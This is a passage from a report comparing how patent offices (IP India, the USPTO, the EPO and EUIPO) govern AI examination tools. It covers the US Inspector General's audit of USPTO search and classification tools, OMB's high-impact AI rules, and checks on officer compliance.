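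As with a signature, an officer can complete a declaration without having done the review. The declaration may still remind careful officers of their duties, and a false one would give a supervisor clear grounds to discipline the officer.

The office may also set up a committee to approve tools, run pilot studies, review errors and complaints, and revise the guidelines. The committee must include examiners, Controllers, IT officers and quality management staff, all of whom work for the office, and its members must cover the different technology groups. The committee could consult outside AI experts, but the guidelines don't give them seats.

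Training, independent audits, impact assessments and incident reporting are optional too. Optional training is a particular problem because the other rules depend on officers knowing how AI tools fail. The guidelines set no penalty for breaches and give applicants no separate remedy, so an applicant who suspects a breach would still have to use the ordinary appeal.

### The US audit of two AI tools

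*USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), an audit by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, examined whether the USPTO can show that its AI tools work. It covered two of the six tools the agency had in March 2024: the classification tool that applies the C* label and the patent search tool.

The USPTO had defined who was responsible for each tool, and those people understood their roles. But the agency had no specific, measurable objectives for either tool, and the auditors couldn't trace the technical specifications back to what the tools were supposed to achieve.

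By July 2024 the USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on the search tool and another $6.7 million on the old and new versions of the classification tool. An official told the auditors that the agency had broadly defined success for the search tool as releasing it. The agency counted how many examiners used the tool but didn't track whether their searches got better. The tool may well be worth the money, but the USPTO couldn't show it. The agency had begun to collect evidence on whether the tool made searches more thorough and reduced repeated work.

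The USPTO could have written a measurable objective without much difficulty. For example, it could have taken 500 applications, asked two experts to search each one without AI, and required the tool to place the best document they found in its top 100 results at least 70 percent of the time. The right percentage is debatable, but the agency would have known whether the tool had reached it.

The auditors also surveyed patent examiners in August 2024. Of those who had used the search features, 40 percent were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36 percent with Similarity Search. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners (about 21 percent) responded, so the results may not represent the rest. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of search quality, because examiners can't see what the tool missed. Still, the USPTO had good reason to find out why so few of these users were satisfied.

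The USPTO had no risk management plan specifically for AI. It relied on its process for authorising all its IT systems, which focuses on cybersecurity and privacy. That process could stop a tool that leaked unpublished applications, but not one that regularly ranked old catalogues last.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General said the problems arose partly because AI was new and federal guidance was limited. Poor planning also contributed. USPTO officials told the auditors that a former director had required the search tool and that both tools had short deadlines. The auditors found that the agency hadn't consulted examiners before developing the search tool, and had consulted them on the classification tool only after building a prototype.

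The auditors also criticised the USPTO for not giving the public access to the AI search features. Federal law requires the agency to provide public access to its automated search systems, and it had announced that it would release the features. Public access could also have helped test them, since outsiders could have run searches for inventions whose best prior art they already knew.

### The USPTO's response

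In March 2025 the USPTO accepted all five of the audit's recommendations, while maintaining that its AI practices were among the "most robust in the federal government".

The first two recommendations were to set measurable objectives for future AI systems and for the two tools in the audit. The USPTO answered that its software teams already write objectives and success criteria into their project descriptions, and promised to improve them. It had also explored a test comparing AI classification with the contractors' work, to see which was better for finding prior art. This would be a good test, particularly if the people judging the codes didn't know which came from the software.

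The third recommendation was to involve users and the public earlier. The USPTO described teams that include examiners, surveys, and a scheme for staff to suggest uses of AI, which drew more than 100 ideas in a month. In April 2026, officials described a similar step, a plan for small drafting pilots that examiners would design.

The last two recommendations concerned risk management. The USPTO had set up an AI Innovation and Governance Council in January 2024, with members from across the agency. In May it started work on a risk framework, and in October on a policy for staff who use AI, but it hadn't finished either by March 2025. It did have one firm restriction, which kept the newest AI capabilities switched off until a team had discussed how it planned to use them with the chief information officer's staff.

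The USPTO's risk council had also reviewed AI-related risks in December 2024 and rated all of them low in both likelihood and impact. It's hard to see how the council could have known this for search, since the agency had no measure of how often its search tool missed an important document.

Six months after the audit, the USPTO made Similarity Search compulsory for most patent applications, which gave the agency more reason to measure the tool's quality. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General can keep up some pressure by reporting unfinished work to Congress. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), for example, lists audits with recommendations that agencies haven't yet carried out.

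### The 2025 strategy and new federal rules

The USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) came out in January, three months before the audit. It has five focus areas: intellectual property policy, better AI systems, responsible use, staff expertise, and cooperation with other agencies, countries and the public. The strategy warns that, even with proper safeguards, AI can undermine public trust if it is "opaque and unaccountable to human oversight".

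The strategy was closely tied to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The USPTO told the auditors it would wait for the new administration's guidance before deciding on further steps to manage AI risk.

That guidance came in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or other significant effects on rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact if a human oversees it.

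It is debatable whether the definition covers examination tools. The memorandum's list of protected interests includes civil rights, access to critical government services, and strategic assets such as high-value property. It doesn't mention patents, although an applicant could argue that a refusal affects access to a critical government service.

It's also unclear when an AI output becomes "a principal basis" for a decision. The C* label affects who examines an application, but doesn't decide whether the USPTO grants a patent. A search list is closer to the definition, at least when an examiner looks no further than the list, as B did. The definition would fit best if an examiner adopted a refusal from an AI draft after checking only its quotations. The USPTO would probably answer that the principal basis is the examiner's own reading of the documents, but that's convincing only if examiners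 do read them.

If a tool counts as high-impact, the agency must test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. It must also seek feedback from users and the public, and give affected people a way to contest the result. Applicants can already appeal a refusal, but testing and monitoring would address several of the weaknesses the audit found. However, agencies decide for themselves which systems qualify, and the memorandum allows waivers and exempts some small pilots. The USPTO could therefore pilot its drafting tools before the full requirements applied.

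Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements, and until December 2025 to adopt a policy on generative AI. FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* describes an audit of the US Department of Agriculture, which had met neither requirement.

### General rules at the EPO and EUIPO

Several of the EPO's safeguards apply whatever tools an examiner uses. The three-member examining division is the most important, but the office's search reports also come with a sheet that lists the databases, technical codes and keywords used. An applicant could see from the sheet, for example, that the examiner never tried "dasher" as another word for a scraper. The sheet is less informative about a vector search, because a list of keywords doesn't show why the program ranked one document above another.

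The European Patent Convention also requires independent auditors to examine the EPO's accounts. They could find that the office had overpaid for a search tool, but a financial audit would not normally test how many documents the tool misses.

At EUIPO, each decision must identify the responsible official, and a seal can replace the signature. Unlike the EPO, EUIPO is also overseen by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU bodies handle personal data and, under the AI Act, supervises their AI systems. But the supervisor would have few specific duties to enforce for a search or drafting tool that isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

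### How the safeguards compare

The table's EPO entries are general examination rules, while many of the entries for India and the USPTO are specifically about AI.

| Safeguard | IP India | USPTO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Required; AI doesn't reduce the officer's responsibility | Required; a primary examiner signs patent decisions and an examining attorney decides trademark refusals | Required; normally three examiners |
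| Duty to verify | Required, with conditions for each use of AI | Primary examiners must review an assistant's work before signing | The other two members must consider the case individually |
| Record of use | Optional, except that reasons must mention reliance on machine translation | Required for AI searches, but the search rules don't cover summaries | Search sheet with databases, codes and keywords |
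| Disclosure to applicants | Office may disclose records of AI use | Search history in the application file, with some confidential details left out | Search sheet available; draft decisions kept out of the public file |
| Confidentiality | No unpublished applications or internal records in public AI tools | Applications confidential until publication; new AI capabilities off until staff review the proposed use | Applications confidential until publication |
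| Independent audit | Optional | Audits by the Inspector General and GAO | Required for the accounts |

Of the offices in this table, IP India sets the most detailed duties for individual officers, while the USPTO has better records of AI searches and stronger outside auditors. An office could combine these approaches without much difficulty. If IP India kept the prompts and outputs from its officers' AI work, an auditor could check whether the officers had verified each match. The USPTO's auditors would have a clearer standard for judging its planned drafting tool if the office adopted India's rule that officers must check every mapped feature in context.

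### Whether offices follow their own rules

India's guidelines are too recent for there to be much evidence of compliance. The proposed declarations would show what officers report about their own work, which may differ from what they do. The US Department of Agriculture has a similar problem because its list of AI tools relies on annual self-reporting. Its auditors warned that self-reporting "can create a false sense of security", according to FEDmanager.

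IP India could check its officers' declarations against computer logs. If the officers in one technology group declared no use of AI for a month, but the network recorded hundreds of visits to public chatbots, a supervisor would have reason to investigate. The logs wouldn't show AI use on personal phones or whether an officer had thought independently. An auditor could examine independent thinking more directly by asking a few officers to explain recent decisions without their notes.

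Outsiders can check whether examiners follow some of the USPTO's rules. For example, they can sample published application files and see whether the search history includes the compulsory AI search and its query. A complete history would be good evidence that the examiner ran the search, but not that the examiner read the results.

The USPTO also relies on its quality reviewers to find mistakes in examiners' work. An audit by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the agency did not ensure that anyone assessed the reviews that had found an examiner's work compliant. This gap matters for allowances like B's, which would look normal in the file. The audit also found that the agency left certain errors out of its annual performance reports. The USPTO accepted the auditors' six recommendations and was working on them.
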